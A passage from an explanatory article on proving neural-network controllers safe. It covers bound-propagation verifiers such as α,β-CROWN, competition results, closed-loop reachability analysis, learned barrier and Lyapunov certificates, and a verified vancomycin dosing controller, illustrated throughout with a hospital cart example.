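We can see why by turning a logical formula into a ReLU network. Let each input lie between 0 and 1, with 0 for false and 1 for true. For the clause "a or b or not c", add the neuron ReLU(c − a − b), which returns 0 if the clause is true and 1 if it is false. For each input x, also add x − ReLU(2x − 1), which is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. A network with one layer of ReLU neurons can compute the sum of all these terms, which is 0 exactly when the inputs are all 0 or 1 and satisfy every clause. So a fast way to decide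 whether the network's output is always positive would also be a fast way to decide whether such a formula can be satisfied.

The result concerns the worst case. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a yearly contest between verification programs. The contest included 100 networks built in this way from random formulas with up to 100 variables, and four programs solved all of them.

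### Bounds instead of enumeration

Most current tools compute limits that the output can't exceed, instead of listing the combinations. They look more closely only where those limits are too loose.

The simplest limits are intervals. For x between 1 and 3, the first term of the two-neuron controller lies between 0.5 and 1.5 and the second between 0 and 0.5, so their difference lies between 0 and 1.5. These limits are sound but too loose to prove that u is at most 1, because the upper limit combines the first term's value at x = 3 with the second term's value at x = 1, and x can't be both at once.

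Linear bounds keep the connection with x. If a neuron's input z can be anywhere between l, which is negative, and h, which is positive, then

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ h(z − l)/(h − l)

for any α between 0 and 1. The second neuron's input is x − 2, which lies between −1 and 1. Replacing that neuron by its lower line gives

u ≤ 0.5x − 0.5α(x − 2).

With α = 0, this only shows that u is at most 1.5. With α = 1, the terms in x cancel and the bound is 1, which proves the property. The upper line gives u ≥ 0.25x + 0.25, which is at least 0.5, so the linear bounds are exact in this case.

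CROWN does this for whole networks. It starts at the output and replaces neurons by lines, layer by layer, until it reaches the inputs. The result is a linear function of the inputs, which reaches its minimum when each input with a positive coefficient has its smallest value and each input with a negative coefficient has its largest. The tool α,β-CROWN also adjusts the α of each neuron to tighten the bound, much as training adjusts weights. Every α between 0 and 1 gives a sound bound, so a bad choice loosens the bound but can't produce a false proof.

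If the bounds are still too loose, the tool divides the problem into parts, which is called *branch and bound*. A program that used α = 0 could treat distances below and above 2 metres separately. The second neuron is inactive in one part and active in the other, so both bounds become exact. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain that the tool drops each part once its bound proves the property and splits the rest again. It can process tens of thousands of parts at once on a graphics processor. If it keeps splitting until every neuron in a ReLU network is fixed as active or inactive, it gets an exact answer, but this may take far too long.

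### From ACAS Xu to larger networks

The standard test case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It has 45 networks, each with 300 ReLUs in six layers. Each network's five inputs describe the positions and movements of two aircraft, and its five outputs are scores for the possible turn advisories. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. A typical property to verify is that if the other aircraft is far away and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a certain value.

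In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues introduced Reluplex, the first program to verify many such properties of these networks. Reluplex extends the simplex method for linear programs. It starts with only the linear constraints, so a neuron's output need not match its input, and then repairs the mismatches one at a time. It splits a neuron into its active and inactive cases only if that neuron keeps needing repair. This avoids most of the combinations of cases, but according to Ladner and colleagues, the original run times ranged from seconds to days and some runs never finished.

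In the 2026 contest, three tools answered all 186 ACAS Xu questions within the limit of 116 seconds per question. They proved the property in 139 cases and found counterexamples in the other 47. α,β-CROWN completed many of the proofs in about two seconds each. Some of this speed comes from graphics processors, so the comparison with 2017 doesn't measure progress in algorithms alone.

α,β-CROWN won the contest, answering 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, or 94 per cent. The largest network was VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of it. They state that a particular image keeps its classification when someone slightly alters its pixels, from a single pixel to the entire image. Such a proof covers small changes to one photograph. It does not show that the cart's camera recognises every person.

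The number of parameters is a poor predictor of how hard a network is to verify. On a set of 60 questions about much smaller image classifiers, the best tool answered only 38. That set was designed to include cases that α,β-CROWN could not settle in 1,000 seconds. On 45 questions about networks that recognise traffic signs, no tool proved any property, although α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36.

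A proof also depends on the verifier having no bugs. The contest gives 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for an incorrect one. NeuralSAT, an established tool, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and α,β-CROWN gave one such answer. Vibecheck, which came second, gave none, even though its developers wrote it in two months with an AI coding assistant, Claude Code.

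These counts may miss errors, because the organisers usually don't know the right answer and accept a claimed proof unless another tool produces a counterexample. The tool ACT reported proofs of all 200 properties of two image classifiers, while the next best tool reported 123. ACT may have been better at this task, or some of its proofs may be wrong. The people who set the task had already removed cases with easily found counterexamples, and they warn that the task may not expose unsound tools. In the long term, the organisers want tools to output proofs that can be checked.

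### Why the network alone is not enough

A question in this contest usually concerns whether a single pass through a network can produce a wrong output from a given set of inputs. In a closed loop, each output also affects the next input.

The cart's original controller, u = 0.5 ReLU(x), outputs between 0.5 and 1 when x is between 1 and 2, however the cart moves in response. But if a motor fault makes the cart travel 2.5 metres for every metre commanded, then x' = x − 1.25x = −0.25x, and the cart crosses the stopping line on its first step. No property of the network alone can rule this out. A wrong output may also be harmless, because the closed loop may never reach the state that would cause it.

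Sasaki and colleagues include an example with aircraft. One aircraft is descending towards another that is about 130 feet below it. Every second, a network advises the pilot to climb, descend or carry on, and the pilot chooses an acceleration from those that the advisory allows. The aircraft must stay more than 100 feet apart vertically for ten seconds. CORA, a verification tool from the Technical University of Munich, tried four initial rates of descent:

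| Initial descent, feet per second | Pilot always chooses the middle acceleration | Pilot always chooses the worst one |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 | Safe | Safe |
| 22.5 | Safe | Unsafe |
| 25.5 | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| 28.5 | Unsafe | Unsafe |

The networks are the same in both columns, so the result at 22.5 feet per second depends on the pilot.

### Following the closed loop

To verify the closed loop, a program computes its *reachable set* at each step, which contains every state the loop can be in at that time from a given set of starting states. If no reachable set contains a forbidden state, the system is safe for as long as the calculation runs. The exact sets are usually too complicated to compute, so the program encloses each one in a larger set with a simpler shape. It repeats two operations:

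1. Find a set that contains every output the controller can give for the current set of states.
2. Move the states and those outputs through the plant's equation to get a set that contains every possible next state.

Suppose the cart, with its original one-neuron controller, starts between 1 and 2 metres from the line. With plain intervals, u lies between 0.5 and 1. The next distance is x − u, so its smallest value seems to be 1 − 1 = 0 and its largest 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. From [0, 1.5] the controller outputs between 0 and 0.75, which puts the cart between −0.75 and 1.5 metres after the second step. The calculation goes on like this:

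| Step | True reachable set | Plain intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Start | [1, 2] | [1, 2] |
| 1 | [0.5, 1] | [0, 1.5] |
| 2 | [0.25, 0.5] | [−0.75, 1.5] |
| 3 | [0.125, 0.25] | [−1.5, 1.5] |

At the second step the interval includes negative distances, so the program can't rule out that the cart crosses the line, even though it doesn't. The method is sound because each interval contains the true set, but by the third step the interval is 24 times as wide as the true set and still growing, while the true set shrinks.

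The error comes from subtracting u from x as if the two were unrelated. The lower limit of 0 after the first step combines a cart 1 metre away with the output for a cart 2 metres away. If the program instead records that u = 0.5x, it computes the true sets from x' = x − 0.5x = 0.5x after the first step and 0.25x after the second.

### Zonotopes and Taylor models

A *zonotope* stores this dependence by writing each quantity as a centre plus fixed multiples of shared symbols, each of which can take any value from −1 to 1. With one symbol e, the starting distance is x = 1.5 + 0.5e, and u = 0.75 + 0.25e. Because both formulas contain the same e, subtracting u from x gives x' = 0.75 + 0.25e, which ranges from 0.5 to 1. The next step gives 0.375 + 0.125e, which ranges from 0.25 to 0.5.

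The program adds a new symbol whenever it has to approximate. If a neuron's input z may be anywhere between −1 and 1, its output is always within 0.25 of 0.5z + 0.25. The program can therefore write the output as 0.5z + 0.25 + 0.25e₂, where e₂ also ranges from −1 to 1. The *polynomial zonotopes* that CORA uses also allow powers and products of symbols, so they can describe curved sets.

A *Taylor model* is a polynomial in the starting state plus an interval, called the remainder, that bounds the polynomial's error. For the cart's first step, the polynomial is 0.5x and the remainder is zero. In most real systems, the motion involves functions, such as sines, that a polynomial can only approximate, and the remainder bounds the error.

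The remainder can bring back the original problem. Suppose a slippery floor shifts the cart by up to 1 centimetre either way at each step. After one step the cart's distance is 0.5x, with a remainder of ±0.01 metres. The controller's next output, u, is half of that distance, so half of the error cancels when the plant subtracts u. But a simple Taylor model treats the two errors as unrelated and adds them, so the remainder grows to 0.01 + 0.005 + 0.01 = 0.025 metres, including the new slip. The true remainder is 0.015 metres. After four steps the true reachable set is about [0.044, 0.144], but the Taylor model gives [−0.019, 0.206], which is another false alarm.

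A zonotope with a separate symbol for each slip would give the right answer, but it needs a new symbol at every step, so a tool must eventually merge symbols and lose some of the dependence. Tools based on Taylor models can reduce the error by periodically rewriting the set in new variables.

Real plants also move between the controller's decisions. In most of these models, the controller reads the state at regular intervals and holds its output constant in between, while a differential equation describes the motion. The reachable sets have to cover every moment, because a drone could hit a wall between two readings. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (Shen and Chou, 2026) explains how a program does this for a short time step. The program finds a polynomial that approximates the motion and guesses a remainder. It substitutes both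 into the differential equation and integrates. If the resulting error lies inside the guessed remainder, the guess was large enough. Otherwise, the program enlarges the remainder and tries again.

Their own tool, DiffReach, alternates between bounding the network's output with CROWN and following the plant with a Taylor model until the next decision. Some earlier tools did the same but converted the Taylor model into plain intervals before passing it to CROWN, which loses the dependence between quantities, as in the cart example. DiffReach instead makes CROWN use upper and lower lines with the same slope. A pair of parallel lines is a linear Taylor model, so DiffReach doesn't need the conversion.

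CROWN can also bound several steps of the loop together, as one long computation. For a network that predicted ten steps of motion, Shen and Chou found that this gave slightly tighter sets than bounding one step at a time, but took about 100 times as long.

### A small racing car

In 2020 Radoslav Ivanov and colleagues tried closed-loop verification on a model racing car. A neural network steered the car using lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser beams. The researchers trained a dozen networks with two reinforcement-learning algorithms, then tried to prove that the car would take a right-angled turn in a corridor without hitting a wall.

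The proofs worked for networks that used about 40 beams, but the car's real sensor had 1,081. To predict a beam's reading, the verifier has to work out which wall the beam hits from every position the car might be in, so each beam adds to the calculation.

They also drove the real car. Where the corridor resembled the model, verified networks generally drove safely. Elsewhere the car could crash because the lidar sometimes gave false readings, for instance when a shiny surface reflected a beam away. Gat's sonar robot missed smooth walls for the same reason. The proofs covered only a car whose lidar always measured the right distance, so the crashes didn't contradict them.

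### What current tools can prove

The tools have improved since then, although most of the standard problems still give the controller a few exact measurements rather than a sensor scan. Sasaki and colleagues report on a yearly comparison called ARCH-COMP, in which four tools worked on 12 closed-loop problems in 2026. These are some of the results for CORA:

| System | State variables | Time covered | Controller decisions | Result | Run time |
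|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car keeping its distance from the one ahead | 6 | 5 s | 50 | Proved | 3.2 s |
| Quadrotor climbing to a given height | 12 | 5 s | 50 | Proved | 33.4 s |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, ordinary training | 4 | 6 s | 30 | Proved | 411.6 s |
| Same robot, training for robustness | 4 | 6 s | 30 | Proved | 2.3 s |
| Cart balancing a pole | 4 | 10 s | 500 | Proved from a smaller starting set | 227.2 s |
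| Aeroplane | 12 | 2 s | 20 | Violation found | 6.8 s |
| Spacecraft approaching another | 4 | 40 s | 40 | Undecided | 95.0 s |

The quadrotor's controller has three layers of 64 neurons. The proof covers every start within 0.4 metres of a given point in each direction, at speeds of up to 0.4 metres per second along each axis.

The spacecraft has a third as many state variables, yet CORA could not determine whether it stays within its speed limit. Simulated runs looked stable, but the computed set "explodes over time". The size of the starting set is probably part of the reason, since the spacecraft can begin anywhere in a square 36 metres wide. Size also mattered for the pole-balancing cart, where CORA succeeded only after its developers reduced the starting set to 40 per cent of its width in each of four dimensions, which leaves about 2.6 per cent of its volume.

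For the aeroplane, CORA first simulated random runs and found one that left the safe region. Because simulations contain rounding and approximation errors, CORA then confirmed the violation by using reachability analysis on that single run. This is much easier than proving safety, because the calculation starts from one point and the sets it computes stay small.

The two obstacle-avoiding robots differ only in how their controllers were trained, but CORA verified the second about 180 times as fast as the first. The first controller was trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, which improves its action at individual states. The second was trained on whole sets of states, which favours networks whose output varies little across a set. CORA could verify the first controller only by repeatedly splitting the starting set.

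Shen and Chou train networks for the same purpose by adding a penalty for large reachable sets. In their tests on a quadrotor and on a robot that pushes a T-shaped block, the penalty made the reachable sets substantially smaller and the networks only slightly less accurate. An engineer who intends to verify a controller should therefore take verification into account when training it.

One of the four tools, immrax, could not model a controller that holds its output between readings, so it treated the controller as responding continuously. Its results may be sound, but they apply to a slightly different closed loop from the one in the problem.

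DiffReach's run times are much shorter than these. Shen and Chou used it to compute reachable sets for a swarm of six linked quadrotors, with 72 state variables, over 100 steps of 0.02 seconds. This took 0.2 seconds on a graphics processor, compared with 0.14 seconds for a single quadrotor. In the position variables, the sets were on average 1.37 times as wide as those from 100,000 simulated runs. Because simulation can miss extreme cases and so underestimate the true width, the real excess is probably smaller.

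CORA took 33 seconds for one quadrotor, but on a harder problem. DiffReach covered 2 seconds of flight instead of 5, and its starting set allowed errors of only 0.05 in each position and velocity, an eighth of the range in the ARCH-COMP problem. Analysis as fast as DiffReach's lets a robot compute reachable sets while it operates and reject plans whose sets touch an obstacle. If the robot predicts its motion with a trained network, though, the guarantee holds only for that network's predictions.

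A robot arm with ten joints and 40 state variables was harder to verify than the swarm. Over one second, the computed range for its hand's position was 1.75 times as wide as the simulated range in one direction and almost twice as wide in the other. Splitting the starting set into 512 parts reduced these ratios to about 1.5 and 1.4, and the calculation still took less than 0.4 seconds.

### What limits the method

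Errors grow over time because every step starts from the previous step's enlarged set. A larger set leaves more neurons that could be either active or inactive, which loosens the bounds on the controller and makes the next set larger. In a test of a neural quadrotor controller, Shen and Chou extended the calculation to five times its original length. For 42 per cent of starting sets the result became infinite, so nothing was proved for them. For the rest, the typical computed volume was 18.6 times the simulated one. Splitting the starting set along the quadrotor's tilt and heading angles reduced the failures to 24 per cent and the ratio to 6.2.

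Splitting helps less when there are many state variables. Cutting a starting set in half along every dimension produces 4,096 parts for 12 variables and about 5 × 10²¹ for 72, so a tool has to select the few dimensions that matter most. Precise Taylor models also take much more computation as the number of variables grows. A polynomial of degree four in 12 state variables and time can have 2,380 terms, while one in 72 state variables and time can have more than 1.3 million, and each state variable requires its own polynomial. DiffReach keeps only the linear terms and a few quadratic ones, which is why it can handle the swarm, but its sets are looser when the motion curves sharply.

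Even an exact calculation covers only the steps that the program has computed. This is enough for a goal with a deadline. If the cart starts between 1 and 2 metres from the line, its reachable set after five steps is [0.03125, 0.0625], so it always comes within 0.1 metres by then. But a proof that a quadrotor stays at the right height for 5 seconds does not show what it does in the sixth. Extending the calculation covers more time, but still a limited amount. To cover a flight of any length, an engineer needs a condition that, if true at one step, is also true at the next.

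## How is a learned controller proved safe or stable for all time?

A *certificate* is a function that assigns a number to every state of the closed loop, chosen so that a condition on a single step proves a property of all later steps. Barrier functions are certificates that prove safety, and Lyapunov functions are certificates that prove the system converges to a target. Neither method requires computing the system's states forward in time, so both avoid the errors that accumulate in long reachability calculations.

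### Barrier functions

For a system that moves in steps, B is a *barrier function* if it meets three conditions:

1. B(x) ≤ 0 for every starting state x.
2. B(x) > 0 for every forbidden state x.
3. If B(x) ≤ 0, then B(x') ≤ 0 for the next state x'.

The system starts where B is at most 0 (condition 1), and every step keeps it there (condition 3), so it stays there forever. None of these states is forbidden (condition 2).

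For the hospital cart with its one-neuron controller, take B(x) = −x, where x is the distance to the stopping line. The cart starts at or before the line, where B is at most 0. The forbidden states are those past the line, where x is negative and B is positive. If x is at least 0, the controller outputs 0.5x and the next distance, x' = 0.5x, is also at least 0. B therefore stays at most 0, and the cart never crosses the line.

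Every safe system that moves in steps has a barrier function, such as the function that is 0 at each state the system can reach and 1 everywhere else. That function doesn't help prove safety, because writing it down requires already knowing the reachable states. The hard part is finding a barrier function simple enough to check.

If the system moves continuously, condition 3 becomes a requirement that B be falling everywhere on the boundary, where B is 0. The system then cannot reach a forbidden state, because B would have to rise through 0 to get there.

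### Lyapunov functions

A Lyapunov function V is 0 at the target, positive everywhere else, and decreases with each step. It is the continuous counterpart of the rule number that falls in Nilsson's proof for teleo-reactive programs. For the cart, whose target is x = 0, V(x) = x² is a Lyapunov function. Each step halves x, so V falls from x² to (0.5x)² = 0.25x², a decrease of 0.75x².

When the cart starts 2 metres from the line, V takes the values 4, 1, 0.25, 0.0625, 0.0156 and 0.0039. The cart is within 0.1 metres of the line once V is at most 0.01, which takes five steps. The same formula gives five steps from 1.7 metres and nine from 40 metres, although the original test covered only the start at 2 metres. The closed loop therefore meets both its safety property and its goal.

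A plain fall isn't always enough. Suppose a different controller took the cart from x to (x + 1)/2 whenever x was more than 1 metre, and to x/2 otherwise. From 2 metres the cart would go to 1.5, 1.25, 1.125 and so on. V would fall at every step, yet the cart would never get as close as 1 metre. In their tutorial on the verifier α,β-CROWN, Li and colleagues rule this out by requiring V to fall by at least a fixed fraction κ:

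V(x') ≤ (1 − κ)V(x).

After k steps, V is then at most (1 − κ)^k times its starting value. For the cart, κ is 0.75. The bad controller is a counterexample only because its output jumps at 1 metre, which a ReLU network's output can't do. If the closed loop is continuous and stays within a bounded region, any decrease in V at each step is enough for the system to approach the target, but it doesn't limit how long that takes.

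The same functions also show how much model error is tolerable. Suppose the cart moves m metres for every metre commanded, where m can change from step to step. Then x' = (1 − 0.5m)x, and the barrier condition holds as long as m is at most 2. The faulty motor from the previous section, with m = 2.5, violates it. If m always lies between 0.5 and 1.5, in any sequence, each step leaves between 25 and 75 per cent of the distance, so V falls by at least 43 per cent per step and the cart needs at most 11 steps from 2 metres.

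### Staying where the proof holds

An engineer can usually check V only inside a limited region, such as a box that sets a lower and an upper limit for each state variable. Even if V falls on every step that starts in the box, a step may end outside it. For a system with two variables p and q, let V = p² + 100q², and let each variable range from −2 to 2 in the box. A step from (1, 1) to (3, 0) lowers V from 101 to 9 but ends outside the box, where the engineer has not checked that V keeps falling.

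Li and colleagues therefore choose a level ρ and consider the set S of states in the box where V is below ρ. They ask the verifier to prove, for every x in the box, that

V(x) ≥ ρ, or V(x') ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) and x' is in the box.

If x is in S, the second alternative must hold. The next state is then in the box with V below ρ, so it is also in S. The system therefore never leaves S, and V keeps decreasing. S is an example of the kind of domain that Burridge, Rizzi and Koditschek needed for chaining controllers. If S contains no forbidden state, V also serves as a barrier function.

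The verifier proves the inequality by bounding it over the box and splitting the box where the bounds are too loose. For the cart, it has to show that V(x) − V(x') is positive. Over distances from 0.1 to 2 metres, plain interval arithmetic bounds V(x) between 0.01 and 4 and V(x') between 0.0025 and 1. This gives a lower bound of −0.99 on the difference, which is too loose to prove the inequality. On a smaller piece from l to h, the lower bound is l² − 0.25h², which is positive if h is less than twice l. Splitting the range at 0.19, 0.36, 0.68 and 1.29 metres gives five pieces that all meet this condition.

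Continuing down to x = 0 in this way would take infinitely many pieces. Near the target, V falls so little that any error in the bounds hides the fall. So verifiers usually leave out a small neighbourhood of the target and prove that the system enters it and stays there. This is enough for the cart, which only has to come within 0.1 metres of the target.

### Learning a certificate

For the cart, x² is an obvious guess, but few real systems have an obvious certificate. Abate (2025), in *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, describes how to train a neural network to be one. A *neural proof* has two parts: a proof rule, such as the three barrier conditions, and a network that satisfies it. A program finds the network by repeating these steps:

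1. A learner trains a candidate network on sample states, with a penalty wherever the candidate breaks the rule.
2. A sound verifier searches the whole region for a state where the candidate breaks the rule.
3. If the verifier finds such a state, the learner adds it to the samples and trains again. If the verifier proves there is none, the candidate is a certificate.

Suppose the learner has sampled the cart only at 1 and 2 metres and proposes V(x) = |x − 0.2|. In one step, V falls from 0.8 to 0.3 starting at the first sample and from 1.8 to 0.8 starting at the second. But the verifier finds a counterexample at x = 0.2, where V is 0 although the cart hasn't arrived, and the next step raises V to 0.1. Once 0.2 is added to its samples, the learner has to propose a different function.

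The learner's mistakes don't make the result unsound, because a certificate is accepted only if it passes the verifier's check. The same loop can train the controller together with its certificate. However, the loop may never finish, and a failure to find a certificate doesn't show that the system is unsafe.

Verification is usually the slow step. Many programs use an SMT solver, which looks for numbers that satisfy a set of equations and inequalities and becomes much slower as networks grow. Abate mentions a variant that drops the solver and uses the training samples to estimate how reliable the certificate is. This scales better, but it gives a statistical guarantee rather than a proof for every state.

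Li and colleagues say that training on counterexamples also tends to need a carefully chosen starting network and may produce a certificate that is hard to verify. They recommend *certified training*, which computes the penalty from α,β-CROWN's bounds over whole boxes of states instead of from single states. The learner can reduce this penalty by ordinary gradient descent, and it splits a box when the bounds stay too loose. On a two-dimensional quadrotor model, the resulting networks were five times as fast to verify as those trained on counterexamples. This is the only such comparison in the tutorial.

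*Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues, 2026) removes the separate verifier. In each round of training, the program uses zonotopes to enclose the values of the barrier certificate B over all starting states and over all forbidden states. Where B is 0, it also encloses the rate at which B changes as the system moves, which must be negative. The training penalty is positive if any enclosure reaches a value that breaks a condition. Since the enclosures contain every possible value, a penalty of exactly zero proves that the conditions hold.

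The boundary is the hard part because it moves whenever training changes the network. The program finds it again in every round by splitting the state space and discarding the parts where B can't be 0.

### How far learned certificates scale

Kranzlmüller and colleagues tested their method on 13 systems with two to nine state variables, starting from ten random networks for each. Every run succeeded, and the average time per system ranged from 0.5 to 19 seconds. FOSSIL, an established tool that uses the train-and-verify loop, failed in some runs on three of the systems. On a linear system with eight variables, FOSSIL averaged 48 seconds and the new method 1 second. But FOSSIL was faster on four systems, including one where it took 0.1 seconds and the new method took 19.

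The perfect success rate also depended on choosing a suitable network for each system. In a separate comparison on a linear system with four variables, the simplest network succeeded in every run, while the deepest succeeded in 30 to 50 per cent of runs. On a system with exponential terms, the simplest network never succeeded. All of these networks were tiny, with at most ten neurons in a layer. The 13 systems are fixed equations without a neural controller, so the results show how well certificates can be learned but don't test the verification of learned controllers.

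Larger certificate networks need a faster verifier. Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, extended the method behind CROWN to bound a network's slope as well as its value. For continuous motion, whether B rises or falls depends on its slope and on the direction in which the system moves. Their program bounds both, multiplies them, and splits any region where the answer is unclear. They compared it with the SMT solver dReal on six systems with two to four state variables:

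| Neurons in each hidden layer of B | Regions examined | Time | Time for dReal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64, 64 | 1,432 | 1.7 s | 635 s |
| 64, 64 | 3,554 | 5.8 s | 1,820 s |
| 64, 64 | 25,446 | 25.4 s | Timed out |
| 128, 256, 128 | 9,142 | 144.7 s | Timed out |
| 64, 64, 8 | 4,608 | 5.9 s | No result |
| 64, 64 | 3,026,098 | 2,147 s | No result |

Where dReal finished, the new program was more than 300 times as fast, even though it ran on an old graphics card. But it took 36 minutes on the fairly small network in the last row, where it had to examine three million regions. Vertovec and colleagues used networks built from a smooth function, tanh, so they didn't compare their program with the faster verifiers for ReLU networks.

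Their certificates are *control* barrier functions, which prove that at each state some permitted action keeps the system inside the boundary, as in the corridor game. This is weaker than proving that a given controller is safe. To verify a trained controller, the engineer has to check the action it outputs, which adds a second network to the inequality. α,β-CROWN can handle this because it treats the controller, plant and certificate as a single computation.

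Nine state variables are few compared with the 72 in the previous section's quadrotor swarm, but much larger systems can be certified if they have a helpful structure. In *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026) report certificates for a road network with 1,000 state variables and a network of oscillators with 13,659. Both systems are *monotone*, meaning that raising any variable now never lowers any variable later. Queues for hospital lifts may behave like this, since a longer queue now doesn't shorten any queue later. The method also requires that raising a variable never make a forbidden state acceptable. A rule that forbids more than 20 people in a corridor meets this requirement, because adding people to an overcrowded corridor never brings it within the limit.

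Alavi and colleagues proved that such a system is safe exactly when it has a barrier function that is itself monotone. This makes the conditions much easier to check. Let f(x) be the next state from x, and take a cell whose lowest corner is l and whose highest corner is h. The third barrier condition holds throughout the cell if

B(l) > 0 or B(f(h)) ≤ 0.

In the first case, B is positive everywhere in the cell, so the condition doesn't apply there. In the second, every state in the cell leads to a state no higher than f(h), where B is at most 0. One simulated step from one corner therefore covers infinitely many states, and the engineer needs a simulator but no equations. With a suitable division into cells, the number of simulated steps grows linearly with the number of variables.

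The guarantee depends on the system being monotone, which no finite number of simulated steps can establish. Alavi and colleagues expect engineers to know this from the physics, but a learned controller can destroy monotonicity. With the faulty motor, for example, x' = −0.25x, so a cart that starts further away ends up further past the line. Any system can be embedded in a larger monotone one, but the larger system only bounds the original's behaviour, and the bounds may be too loose to prove anything.

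### Random disturbances

The conditions so far must hold under every possible disturbance. If a disturbance is rare but its size has no useful bound, a barrier function may not exist, and the engineer can instead try to prove that failure is unlikely.

Suppose that at each step the cart halves its distance to the line with probability 0.9. With probability 0.1, someone pushes it back and the distance doubles. There is a staircase twenty metres from the line. A run of pushes can take the cart that far, so the cart isn't safe in the strict sense.

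A *supermartingale* is a quantity whose expected value after a step is no higher than its present value. If a supermartingale V is never negative, the probability that it ever reaches a level L is at most its starting value divided by L. This is because if we stop each run as soon as V reaches L, the average of V over all runs still can't exceed the starting value. V is at least L in the runs that reached L and at least zero in the rest, so the average is at least L times the fraction of runs that reached L.

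For the cart, the expected next distance is 0.9 × 0.5x + 0.1 × 2x = 0.65x, so V = x is a supermartingale. Starting at 2 metres, the cart has at most a 2/20, or 10 per cent, chance of ever reaching the stairs. V = x³ is also a supermartingale, because its expected value after a step is about 0.91x³, and it gives a much tighter limit of 2³/20³, or 0.1 per cent. The exact probability is about 0.015 per cent. The still lower figure from V = x⁴ is not a valid limit, because the expected value of x⁴ rises after a step.

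A similar argument shows that the cart arrives. After 20 steps the expected distance is 2 × 0.65²⁰, or about 0.0004 metres. The probability that the cart is still more than 0.1 metres away is therefore at most 0.4 per cent, because a higher probability would make the expected distance larger than that. This bound falls towards zero as the number of steps grows, so the cart arrives with probability 1. It could still be pushed back at every step for ever, but the probability of that is zero.

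Abate lists supermartingale rules for most of the properties that temporal logic can express, including reaching a target, returning to it again and again, and reaching it while avoiding forbidden states. In each case a learner can train a network to be the supermartingale. The result depends on the assumed probabilities being correct. In this example, the chance of a push must be at most 0.1 at every step, whatever happened before, so someone who keeps pushing the cart would break the assumption.

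### Proving an envelope first

Learned certificates are formulas that are hard to read. In an older approach, engineers work out by hand what a controller must do to be safe, prove that this is sufficient, and then check that the network does it. The set of actions allowed in each state is called an *envelope*.

The earlier formula in differential dynamic logic describes such an envelope: a cart with speed v, which accelerates and brakes at 1 metre per second squared, may accelerate for the next half second only if a condition C holds. The proof uses the invariant

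x ≥ v²/2,

which means that the cart can still stop before the line. While the cart brakes, both sides shrink at the same rate v, so the invariant stays true. While it accelerates for t seconds, the margin x − v²/2 shrinks by 2vt + t², which is at most v + 0.25 within half a second. The cart may therefore accelerate if

x ≥ v²/2 + v + 0.25.

This is C, which requires 1.75 metres at 1 metre per second, as before. The proof holds for all time and for any controller that satisfies C.

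Now suppose a network computes a score from x and v, and the cart accelerates when the score is positive and brakes otherwise. The engineer uses a network verifier to check that C is true in every state where v ≥ 0, x ≥ v²/2 and the score is positive. This check concerns a single pass through the network and does not involve time or motion. If it succeeds, the earlier proof applies to the network, and the cart never crosses the line.

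Samuel Teuber, Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer (2024) worked out this combination in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*. They showed how to turn a proved envelope into a condition on a network, so that any network shown to meet the condition inherits the safety proof. These conditions usually contain terms such as v², but most network verifiers accept only linear conditions, so the paper also gives a way to break polynomial conditions into linear ones without losing exactness.

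When the cart's speed is at most 1 metre per second, v² is at most v, so C holds whenever x ≥ 1.5v + 0.25. A verifier can check this linear condition instead, although it is a little stricter than C. At half a metre per second, it requires 1 metre, while C requires only 0.875.

Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer applied their method to networks that advise pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. They proved two scenarios safe without any time limit, and in others they found the regions where the advice could lead to a collision. The previous section's reachability result for a similar problem covered ten seconds.

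An engineer who retrains the network has to repeat only the second check, since the envelope stays valid. The method requires finding the envelope, which is practical for a cart or a pair of aircraft but much harder for a walking robot. It can also reject a safe network that accelerates outside C only in states the closed loop never reaches. The envelope guarantees only safety, so a network that always brakes passes every such test.

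### A drug-dosing controller

In *Vancomycert*, Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026) used the same division of labour for a controller that doses vancomycin, an antibiotic for severe infections. Too much of the drug in the blood can damage the kidneys, and too little may leave the infection untreated. Their network chooses a dose every 12 hours from five inputs: the patient's current drug concentration, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. They trained it on synthetic data meant to resemble doctors' decisions.

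The plant is a simple model that treats the body as a single volume. After a dose D, the concentration rises as the body absorbs the drug and then falls as the body removes it:

C(D, t) = D · kₐ / (V_d (kₐ − kₑ)) · (e^(−kₑt) − e^(−kₐt)).

Here kₐ and kₑ are the patient's rates of absorption and elimination, and V_d is the volume. The safety property is that the total concentration, summed over all doses, never exceeds a limit C_safe.

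Sirman and colleagues looked for a property of the network alone that would be enough to guarantee this. Their property, ψ, requires that whenever the present concentration c is at most C_safe, c plus the highest concentration that the new dose can add is also at most C_safe. The peak comes at a time that depends only on kₐ and kₑ, so its height is proportional to the dose, which makes ψ a linear condition on the network's output. For example, if the limit is 20 units, the patient's concentration is 12, and every 100 milligrams add at most 1 unit, the network may prescribe up to 800 milligrams.

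Two programs divided the proof between them:

- Marabou, a successor of the network verifier Reluplex, proved that the network satisfies ψ.
- Rocq, a proof assistant that checks every step of a mathematical argument, proved that any dosing rule satisfying ψ keeps the concentration within the limit for any number of doses.

The Rocq proof is an induction over the doses. When the controller chooses a dose, the total is within the limit. The drug already in the blood can only decline from then on, and the new dose adds no more than its peak, so the total is still within the limit when the next dose is due. The interval between doses must be at least as long as a dose takes to reach its peak, because otherwise the previous dose would still be raising the concentration after the controller measured it.

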